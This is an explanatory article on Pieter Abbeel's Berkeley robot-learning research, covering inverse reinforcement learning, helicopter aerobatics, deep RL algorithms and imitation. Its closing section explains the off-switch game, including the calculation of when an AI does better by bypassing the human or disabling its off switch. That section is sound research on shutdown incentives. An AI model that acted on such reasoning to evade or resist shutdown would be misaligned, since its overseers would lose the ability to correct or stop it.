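# Pieter Abbeel's Robot Learning Lab at Berkeley and its work on learning from people

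## Learning a reward from demonstrations, 2004 to 2010

Pieter Abbeel (born in Antwerp in 1977) is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Robot Learning Lab and co-directs the Berkeley AI Research Lab. He studies how robots can learn skills from a person's demonstrations or their own trial and error instead of from hand-written instructions. After a degree at KU Leuven, he became the first PhD student of Andrew Ng, then a new professor at Stanford. Ng had written his own thesis on autonomous helicopter flight, and he told Stanford News (2019) that Abbeel and Adam Coates, another early student, did "a phenomenal job" of extending that work. Abbeel completed his thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning and Reinforcement Learning with Application to Robotic Control*, in 2008, then moved to Berkeley and founded the lab.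 The computing society ACM (2022) awarded him its Prize in Computing for work on learning from demonstrations and on deep reinforcement learning.

Robot learning usually starts from a formal model of a task called a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of reaching each next state after a given action) and a reward, which is a number attached to each state. For a car on a highway, the state might be the car's lane and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions might be steering moves. The reward might be a large negative number for a collision and a small positive one for keeping right. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trial and error to learn a policy that maximizes total reward. The total usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead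 by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1.

Writing a reward function for driving is hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out that a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, and the number of lane changes. They wrote that they could both drive but could not confidently assign weights to these factors. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

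Demonstrating a task is easier than specifying a reward function for it. The simplest way to use a demonstration is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state. Because it doesn't capture the reasons for those actions, the learner has little guidance in situations the expert never met. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the behaviour. For example, a driver who keeps right and pulls out only to pass slower cars presumably has a strong preference for avoiding collisions and a weak one for the right lane. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out this problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. The paper proposed choosing among reward functions by rules of thumb,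 such as preferring the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

### The 2004 algorithm

Abbeel and Ng aimed for a policy that does as well as the expert, rather than trying to find the right reward. They called this approach apprenticeship learning. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature in φ lies between 0 and 1 and measures something like "has just hit another car" or "is in the right lane". The weights w are unknown, and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

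Because the reward is a sum, the expected total reward of a policy π splits in the same way:

value of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If they are merely close, the rewards are close too. Suppose the learner's μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's μ_E. Then

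|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The bound holds for every such w, so nobody needs to know which one the expert had in mind.

What remains is a search for a policy with the right feature expectations:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
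2. Find the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use RL to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse RL step, is the same calculation that a support vector machine (a standard classifier) uses to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here the expert is on one side and all the learner's policies are on the other. When the search stops, for any admissible weights, at least one of the learner's policies scores no more than ε below the expert. The designer can examine the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the designer can compute the mix of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to μ_E, and pick one policy at random in those proportions at the start of each run.

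A second version, the projection method, replaces the optimization in step 2 with simple geometry, and two features are enough to show it. Let them be "in the left lane" and "in the right lane", rescaled so that they read as shares of driving time. The expert is at (0.2, 0.8). The first policy always drives on the left, at (1, 0). The method takes as its weights the arrow from the first policy to the expert, (−0.8, 0.8), which penalizes the left lane and rewards the right. The best policy for that reward always drives on the right, at (0, 1). On this guessed reward it scores 0.8, well above the expert's own 0.48, so the guess cannot be what the expert was maximizing. The method now draws the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and finds the point on it nearest the expert. That point is

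(1, 0) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.8),

which is the expert exactly. The remaining distance is zero and the search ends.

The solution chooses randomly between two policies, driving the whole way on the left with probability 0.2 or the whole way on the right with probability 0.8. Neither policy behaves like the expert, who uses both lanes in a single trip, but their average lane use matches the expert's, and so does their expected reward under any weighting of the two lanes. If the expert also cared about something the features leave out, such as getting past slow cars, the guarantee would not cover it.

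### Guarantees and tests

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems, which hold for both versions. With k features, the search ends after a number of rounds of at most the order of

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ).

The second theorem concerns the number of demonstrations, m. If

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the search ends within that many rounds, with a policy whose reward falls short of the expert's by no more than ε. The number of states appears in neither formula. A huge task with a simple reward therefore needs no more demonstrations than a small one.

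The number of demonstrations required can still be large. With 15 features, a discount of 0.9, an error of 1 and a failure chance of 0.05, the second formula gives 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,200 demonstrations. The driving experiment had 15 features and used one two-minute demonstration, recorded as 1,200 readings. Even if each reading counted as the start of a new demonstration, the formula would require 16 times as many. The theorems cover the worst case, so the evidence that the method works on so little data has to come from the experiments.

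The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing. Abbeel and Ng compared their apprenticeship learning algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any cell that the demonstrations had covered and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region, either the expert's mix of actions there or the most common one. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's score after a few demonstrations. The first copying method needed far more, and the two regional rules never reached that score because one rule per region was too crude to express what the expert did. The comparison favoured apprenticeship learning, since its features were exactly the regions that determined the reward and it could plan with the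 grid's true transition probabilities.

For the driving test, one of the authors drove a simulated car in five styles, always faster than the surrounding traffic. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person chose among the resulting policies by inspection.

| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, expert | Time in collision, learned | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
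| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.0094 |

The learned policies matched each driving style closely. Abbeel and Ng judged this from the feature totals and from how the driving looked, because there was no true reward to score the policies on.

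In the last row, the demonstrator was indifferent to other cars, yet the learned weights put a small positive value on hitting them. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward. Someone who inferred what the driver wanted from the learned weights could therefore be badly wrong, even if the policy drove just as the driver did.

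The "nasty" row shows a different kind of limit. The method copied deliberate crashing as faithfully as careful driving, and the learned car spent slightly more time in collision than its teacher. The mathematics doesn't distinguish good demonstrators from bad ones, because "as good as the expert" means good by the expert's own reward.

People must also supply the features. If the features miss part of the true reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest resulting error in the reward. Giving every state and action its own feature could in principle capture any reward, but k, the number of features, would then be enormous, and the number of demonstrations in the second theorem grows with k. Later researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere replaced the sum of hand-chosen features with a neural network. The method also treats the demonstrator as acting alone, which Hadfield-Menell,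 Dragan and Abbeel later proved, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is not the best way to teach.

Within those limits, the approach also worked on other machines. In lecture slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge describes a car that learned "nice" and "sloppy" ways of crossing a parking lot and then applied them in a new lot. Ge also describes a four-legged robot that learned a reward with 25 features from about 20 labelled footsteps on a simple board, then crossed terrain it had not trained on.

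### Imitation and the choice among rewards

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend), considered the 2004 algorithm closely related to his own plan for training AI safely. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, describes the plan. A human, Hugh, performs a task, and a learner, Arthur, is trained to imitate him until a third system, Eva, can't tell the two apart. The design also draws on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them.

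In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano matched Eva to the support vector machine in step 2 and Arthur to the RL algorithm in step 4, and described the "reward function" as a classifier that recognizes the expert. On this reading, the 2004 paper uses inverse RL as a technique for imitation, which fits the authors' warning about the weights.

He also found that the method can fail when the RL step cannot optimize every weighted sum of features at least as well as the human, as Abbeel and Ng assume it can. Suppose that in a video game the human, Hugh, sometimes collects a star, and the learner, Arthur, cannot master this. Eva may settle on the rule "whoever collects a star is human". Arthur then spends the game chasing stars and scores very little, although he could have matched Hugh's score by other means. Christiano's fix has Hugh examine the rule and stop collecting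 stars, so that Eva has to find some other difference. Hugh and Arthur then converge on a way of playing that both can manage.

Christiano concluded that the 2004 framework can never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a linear measure can detect. This is true of the blended policy, whose totals match the expert's by construction, but not always of a policy the designer picks by hand from the collection. In the two-lane example, if the true reward is only for driving in the right lane, the policy that always drives there gets more reward than the expert did.

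Christiano did not consider imitation's human-level ceiling fatal, since a human who demonstrates with the help of AI systems can show far more than an unaided one. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, on Arbital, he wrote that imitation also had a safety advantage, because a system that imitates badly is unlikely to end up pursuing a goal hostile to its user. The difficulty is getting it to perform well as AI grows more capable, whereas with most other approaches the difficulty is keeping behaviour as intended. But in *Against mimicry* he worried that when a system cannot match a human exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target, and that maximizing some score was the only fallback anyone understood.

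The star example turns on a learner that cannot match the expert. Even when it can, there is the problem that Ng and Russell had noticed: many rewards, and many blends of policies, fit the demonstrations equally well, and the 2004 paper has no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. They kept the requirement that the learner's feature totals match the expert's. Among all the probability distributions over paths that satisfy it, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

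P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z.

Here f(path) is the path's feature totals, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Fitting θ means adjusting it until the predicted feature totals equal the demonstrated ones. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits every behaviour, because it now predicts that the driver picks among all paths with equal probability.

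In the two-lane example, if the car can choose either lane at every step, the maximum entropy method gives the right lane a reward 1.39 higher than the left (the natural logarithm of 4). The car then chooses the right lane with probability 0.8 at each step, so almost any long drive has roughly the expert's mix of lanes, whereas the coin flip produced drives entirely in one lane. The car would also swerve between lanes constantly, because maximum entropy only selects among behaviours that match the expert's on the given features, and neither feature counts lane changes.

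Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, with 22 features for things like road type, speed and turns. When the model was given the start and end of a trip outside its training data, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a fastest-route calculation and 75.3 per cent for an earlier method based on margins. The gains are modest, but unlike the margin method, the model also gives every route a probability, so it can predict a driver's destination partway through a trip.

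### Helicopter aerobatics

While others refined the theory, Abbeel, Coates and Ng applied apprenticeship learning to radio-controlled helicopters. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) flew the first autonomous flip, roll and two kinds of funnel. They wrote the target trajectories for these by hand. That method failed for harder manoeuvres, because a hand-written path may look right but be impossible for any helicopter to fly. A pilot can demonstrate the manoeuvre instead, but even an expert never flies it perfectly.

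Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, reasoned that a good pilot makes different mistakes each time, so the intended flight can be inferred from several flawed ones. Simple averaging does not recover it, because the pilot flies each attempt at a different pace and the average of several possible flights may be physically impossible. The researchers therefore treated the intended flight as a hidden trajectory and each demonstration as a noisy view of it, stretched or squeezed in time. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the timing fixed and estimates the most likely trajectory that obeys an approximate model of the helicopter's physics. It then holds that trajectory fixed and realigns each demonstration in time, using a technique from speech recognition.

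Three additions made this work on a real machine. One term corrects the physics model wherever the demonstrations consistently depart from it. Without that correction, the crude model misjudged vertical acceleration by as much as 3g in some manoeuvres. Another term accounts for the slow drift in position that occurs in any pilot's flying. The third incorporates advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place or that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, although nobody had programmed the algorithm to make loops round.

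The algorithm learned a trajectory and a local model of the physics, rather than weights on features as in 2004. The researchers then chose a reward that penalized departures from the trajectory, and a controller recalculated the best commands 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the full procedure. The researchers collected 20 minutes of general flight data and about ten demonstrations of the manoeuvre, then used the best five or so demonstrations as input. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

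The hardest test of the trajectory learning was the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail pointing at the ground. Hand-written trajectories for it had failed repeatedly, but the learned one worked on the first attempt. The spread in position during rolls fell from about 4.6 metres with the earlier method to 2.3 metres. The helicopter also flew whole airshows, with loops, stall-turns, flips and rolls in rapid sequence. Its typical position error in the first airshow was 3.29 metres, and feeding data from the autonomous flights back into the physics model cut this to 1.75 metres.

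The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Pure imitation could not have achieved this. It was possible because the model treated his errors as noise around the flight he intended. However, if he made the same mistake every time, the model would treat it as part of the intended flight unless the drift term or the advice removed it.

Abbeel and colleagues also landed the helicopter 25 times with its engine off, without damage. In this manoeuvre, the rotor must store enough energy on the way down to cushion the touchdown. The researchers cited the number of successful flights as evidence that the controllers were robust, but offered no formal proof. They noted that successful flights are also the only assurance anyone has about a human pilot.

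Their last manoeuvre was "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. In their tests it spun at 320 degrees per second. Many pilots consider chaos the hardest manoeuvre in aerobatics, and the team never recorded a demonstration of it. They took the trajectory learned from ordinary flips, had the controller steer only the plane of the rotor, and set the spin separately.

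## Deep reinforcement learning and imitation at Berkeley, 2011 to 2019

The driving and helicopter systems worked because people had chosen in advance the features the learner should measure. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) described the labour this took in *Guided Cost Learning*. A table tennis system, for example, used the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Each new task needed new features, and for some tasks nobody can write them down. A camera image of a bottle and its cap may hold all the information a robot needs to screw the cap on, but no one can express that task as a weighted sum of pixel values.

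A neural network can learn its own features. It passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations, called parameters, until the output is right. This meant that a network could learn from demonstrations by copying an expert's actions straight from camera images, and that the reward in inverse RL could be any function a network can represent. But the 2004 guarantee no longer applied, because it required the learner to match a fixed list of feature totals, and no such list exists if the features change during training.

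### From camera image to motor torque

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a network to control an arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The network computed torques for the arm's seven motors from a camera image and the arm's joint readings. Engineers usually use separate programs to locate an object and move the arm. The researchers wanted to know whether training both parts together would work better.

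The network had about 92,000 parameters, while the trial-and-error methods of the time struggled with more than about 100. The researchers therefore left the trial and error to much simpler controllers and had the network imitate them, a procedure called guided policy search:

1. The robot holds the target object in its other gripper, so its position is known. For each of several positions, a simple controller that receives the position as input learns the task by trial and error.
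2. The network learns to produce the controllers' torques from the camera image and joint readings, without the object's position.
3. The controllers practise again, this time staying close to what the network does, and the procedure returns to step 2.

Step 3 deals with a weakness of behavioural cloning. A network that makes a small mistake enters a situation missing from its training data, where it is likely to make a bigger one, so errors compound. Keeping the controllers close to the network's behaviour provides correct actions for the situations the network gets into.

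The robot learned to hang a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, slip the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Each task took three to four hours of training, which included 156 to 288 five-second trials, or 13 to 24 minutes of motion. For comparison, the researchers also trained the vision layers separately to locate the object, then kept them fixed while training the control layers.

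| Task | New positions, trained together | New positions, vision trained separately | Visual distractors, trained together | Visual distractors, vision trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 91.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 40% |
| Toy hammer | 86.7% | 75.0% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Bottle cap | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

Some of these gaps are small, such as 33 successes against 30 in 36 trials with the cube at new positions. The gap with distractors, 35 against 16 in 40 trials, is unlikely to be due to chance. A more conventional design, which passed an estimate of the object's position to the control layers, never got the block into the cube. Its estimates were off by about a centimetre, and many of the tasks allowed only a few millimetres of error.

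The network handled shifts of 10 to 20 centimetres in the target's position. It did poorly when the background changed drastically or when another object touched or hid the target. The researchers still wrote the reward by hand, based on the distance between points on the gripper and their intended positions.

When Finn and colleagues wrote a reward by hand for putting a plate in a dish rack, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. They developed an alternative, guided cost learning, which is inverse RL with a neural network as the reward. It keeps the maximum entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues. Nobody can compute Z, the formula's sum over all possible paths, for a robot arm, so the algorithm estimates it from motions the robot has tried. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward and improving the controller, so the robot increasingly tries motions that score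 well under the current reward. After 25 to 30 demonstrations, the robot placed the plate correctly in every test, while an earlier method always failed. It also poured almonds into a cup with 84.7 per cent success. As in 2004, though, good behaviour did not prove that the algorithm had found the right reward. When the researchers reused the learned pouring reward to train controllers for new cup positions, success fell to 34 per cent.

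### Trust region policy optimization

Guided policy search needs controllers that are given the position of everything during training. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) removed that requirement with TRPO, which trains a large network as the policy directly by trial and error. The algorithm runs the policy for a while, works out which actions turned out well, and changes the network's parameters to make those actions more likely. The hard part is deciding how big the change should be.

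TRPO measures how well an action turned out by its advantage, A(s,a). This is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, minus the total expected when the policy acts as usual from s. An exact formula links the advantages under an old policy π to the value of a new policy π′:

value of π′ = value of π + Σ_s ρ′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s,a).

Here ρ′(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. If the new policy favours actions with positive advantage in the states it visits, it earns more than the old one. But ρ′ is unknown until the new policy has run, and running every candidate would take far too long. TRPO therefore substitutes ρ, the old policy's visits, for which it already has data. The result is the surrogate objective. Apart from constants, it is the average, over actions the old policy took, of

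[π′(a|s) / π(a|s)] × A(s,a).

Suppose an action has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 2. Before any change, the ratio is 1 and the action's term is 2. If the new policy raises the probability to 0.3, the ratio becomes 1.5 and the term rises to 3. For an action with an advantage of −2, the same change would lower the term from −2 to −3, which pushes the algorithm toward making that action less likely.

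At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true objective, so a small enough step that improves one improves the other. A large step can improve the surrogate while making the true objective worse. For example, a simulated walker's data may show that leaning forward a little increases speed. A policy that leans much further will topple into positions the old policy never reached, but the surrogate still weights states by how often the old, upright policy visited them. The advantages are also estimated from a limited sample, and an unrestricted search will exploit their errors. A bad step can do lasting damage because the policy collects its own training data, and the next batch will consist mostly of falls, with little information about how to walk.

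TRPO limits the step with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ_a π(a|s) log[ π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ].

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If there are only two actions and the probability of the first rises from 0.2 to 0.3, that of the second must fall from 0.8 to 0.7, and the divergence is about 0.026. In their locomotion experiments, the researchers limited the divergence, averaged over states, to 0.01, so a policy that made this change in every state would have exceeded the limit. Raising the first probability to 0.26 in every state would have almost reached it.

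The limit on the average is a practical substitute for what the researchers proved. Their theorem is

value of π′ ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL in any state), where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

In this formula the surrogate includes the old policy's value, and ε is the largest advantage in absolute size. At the old policy the right-hand side equals the true value, so maximizing it at every step can never make the policy worse. However, the resulting steps are tiny. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 2, C is 79,200. A step with a KL of 0.01 then carries a penalty of 792, while the surrogate can rise by at most 200. TRPO drops the penalty and caps the average KL instead of the largest. This allows larger steps but loses the guarantee. The researchers found that the policy still tended to improve steadily.

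They tested it on simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk, with five runs of each algorithm. TRPO found the best solutions. An otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty in place of the KL limit managed the easier tasks but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO also learned seven Atari games from screen images. It beat an early version of deep Q-learning, the best-known method for such games, on four of them but scored only 10.8 on Breakout, against 168 for deep Q-learning. TRPO was run only once per game, so these results are better evidence that it can learn varied tasks than of how it compares with other methods. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO in 2017 to train simulated robots on rewards learned from human preferences.

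By then Schulman was at OpenAI. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which he wrote there with Wolski and colleagues, replaced the KL limit with a cut-off on the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. In the example above, the term stops rising at 2.4, so there is no gain from raising the probability past 0.24. The method, PPO, needs only ordinary gradient steps, and it became a standard way to train language models on human feedback after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. PPO is still in use in 2026, but many developers prefer GRPO, a variant from the Chinese company DeepSeek that keeps the cut-off and scores each answer relative to others to the same prompt. Researchers also continue to work on the step limit itself, for example in *TROLL* (2025), on trust regions for language models, and in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned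 Critics and Clipping* (2026).

The PPO experiments also compared versions with and without a limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with cut-offs at 0.8 and 1.2 averaged 0.82, while the version without a limit averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task.

### A cap on expected cost

TRPO limits how fast a policy changes but leaves it free to try anything that might raise the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave the example of a factory arm that could damage itself or harm people nearby while learning to assemble a product. An engineer can subtract a penalty for dangerous behaviour from the reward, but then has to guess its size. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead keeps a separate cost, such as 1 for every moment in an unsafe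 area, and puts a limit d on its expected discounted total. Each update is a TRPO step with one more condition:

maximize the surrogate, subject to average KL ≤ δ and estimated cost of π′ ≤ d.

The algorithm estimates both the new policy's reward and its cost from the old policy's data. If the cost is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back under, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes the step that cuts the cost fastest.

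In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10. It incurred a cost whenever it strayed more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre, and the limit on the total was 10. The cost also included the predicted chance of entering the unsafe area within the next 20 steps, which the researchers added as a safety margin. Over ten runs, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit. A rival method, which adjusts the size of a penalty as it learns, roughly obeyed the limit until the robot learned to run, then exceeded it. Fixed penalties did worse. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

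A policy that meets the limit exactly can still be dangerous, because the limit applies to the average cost. Nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of 100 satisfy a limit of 10. If the cost stands for injuries, all of them happen in that one run. The limit also covers only the dangers that someone has included in the cost, and the algorithm estimates the cost partly from times when the robot has already incurred it.

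Achiam and colleagues did prove a worst-case bound on the expected cost after a step:

d + √(2δ) γε / (1−γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage in any state. With the paper's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,600 times ε, while the constraint limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. The bound therefore allows violations far larger than any observed in the experiments, which were all in simulation.

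### Reusing old experience

TRPO, PPO and CPO all need fresh data after every round of updates, because the surrogate is an average over the current policy's actions. Collecting that data is practical in a simulator but wears out a real robot. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues stored every experience and trained on it repeatedly. Their algorithm trains a second network, Q(s,a), to predict the total reward after taking action a in state s. A stored record of one action, its reward and the next state is enough to correct that prediction, whichever policy chose the action. The policy then shifts towards actions with high predicted totals. It also receives a bonus for entropy, the quantity Ziebart and colleagues maximized, so it keeps trying alternatives instead of settling early on one. On the harder simulated tasks, soft actor-critic learned considerably faster than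 PPO. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real time, though the researchers had to penalize it for pitching too far and for tucking its front legs under its body, its most common ways of failing.

### Teaching through a headset

Imitation avoids the reward problem, but good demonstrations were hard to get for robot arms. A person who guides the arm by hand appears in the camera image, and the network may learn to rely on seeing a human arm. Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues solved this with a $600 virtual-reality headset in *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation* (2017). The operator saw a three-dimensional reconstruction from the PR2's own camera, and so had no information that the robot lacked, and moved the robot's grippers with two hand controllers. The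 researchers recorded the images and movements ten times a second and used them to train networks by behavioural cloning, without a reward or any practice by the robot.

They trained a separate network for each of ten tasks, including pushing a block, attaching wheels to a toy plane, picking up a crumpled cloth and moving two toy fruits in sequence. Each network learned from 60 to 319 demonstrations, or 10 to 25 minutes of recorded motion. Success rates at new starting positions ranged from 80 per cent for the two fruits to 98.9 per cent for pushing. Success at fitting a hammer's claw under a nail rose from 50 per cent with 67 demonstrations to 88.9 per cent with 193. Training the network to predict extra quantities, such as where the gripper would finish, raised success at placing a toy apple on a plate from 80 to 96 per cent.

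Plain copying worked surprisingly well, given the problem of compounding errors. One reason may be that people never perform a movement in quite the same way twice, so the demonstrations included small deviations and recoveries. The tasks were also short, with average demonstrations of between 4 and 12 seconds. The two longest tasks had the lowest success rates, 80 and 83.3 per cent, as one would expect if errors compounded, but they also had some of the fewest demonstrations. Most of the tests used starting positions within the range of the training data. The robots were also often clumsier than their teachers, pausing, taking detours or needing several attempts to grasp an object.

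Zhang, his co-author Xi (Peter) Chen and Abbeel were by then affiliated with both Berkeley and the start-up Embodied Intelligence, later renamed Covariant. Chen had also spent time at OpenAI. Schulman and his colleagues there thanked him and Rocky Duan, another of Abbeel's co-authors, for comments on PPO.

Imitation learning for robot hands now has its own survey, *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025), which cites the Berkeley headset study. In 2026, developers of general-purpose robots commonly begin with imitation on a far larger scale, training one large network on demonstrations of many tasks, often collected by teleoperation. They then use RL to make it faster and more reliable at particular jobs. Imitation comes first because an untrained robot will almost never fold a shirt by accident, so RL has no success to reinforce. Once a robot has learned from people, it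 succeeds some of the time, and RL can then remove its pauses and fumbles and even help it outperform the people who taught it.

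## Uncertain rewards and human preferences, 2016 to 2024

TRPO, soft actor-critic and guided cost learning all maximize a reward function as if it were correct, whether an engineer wrote it or an algorithm inferred it. From 2016 Abbeel also worked with colleagues at Berkeley on what a robot should do when its reward function may be wrong.

Much of this work came out of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the 2000 paper on inverse RL. CHAI's launch grant was $5,555,550 over five years, according to its notice *UC Berkeley* (2016). The funder's announcement, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), named Abbeel among Russell's co-principal investigators and collaborators. CHAI's staff list, *Our People*, lists him as faculty, with AI safety last among his research interests, after deep RL, imitation and several other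 kinds of machine learning.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both are scored by the human's reward, so the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, an expert acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The 2004 algorithm relies on expert demonstrations, but the example shows that these are not always the best way to teach, even when the robot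 expects them. In simulated navigation with 500 randomly drawn rewards, demonstrations chosen to be informative beat expert ones on every measure.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. It started from Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so almost any goal gives a robot a reason to disable its off switch. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so the human can press the switch. The robot aims to maximize U, the action's value to the human, but is unsure what U is.

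Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

switching off: 0,

waiting for a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting wins because the human lets the action go ahead only when it is good. In general, its advantage over the better of the other two options is

min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) },

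which here is the smaller of 6 and 8. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. If the robot is certain of U, the advantage is zero.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × (−20) × p = 6 − 14p.

This falls below zero when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The robot then does best to switch itself off, which is useless but harmless. A more confident robot is a bigger problem because it may do better by bypassing the human. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once yields 7 and waiting yields 9 − 11p, so it does better to act at once when the error rate is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If it is certain that the action is good, it does better to act at once whenever there is any chance of human error.

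A robot should sometimes bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. They modelled a human who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. Designers can't avoid this trade-off by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and strengthening its incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

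### Carey's objection and later extensions

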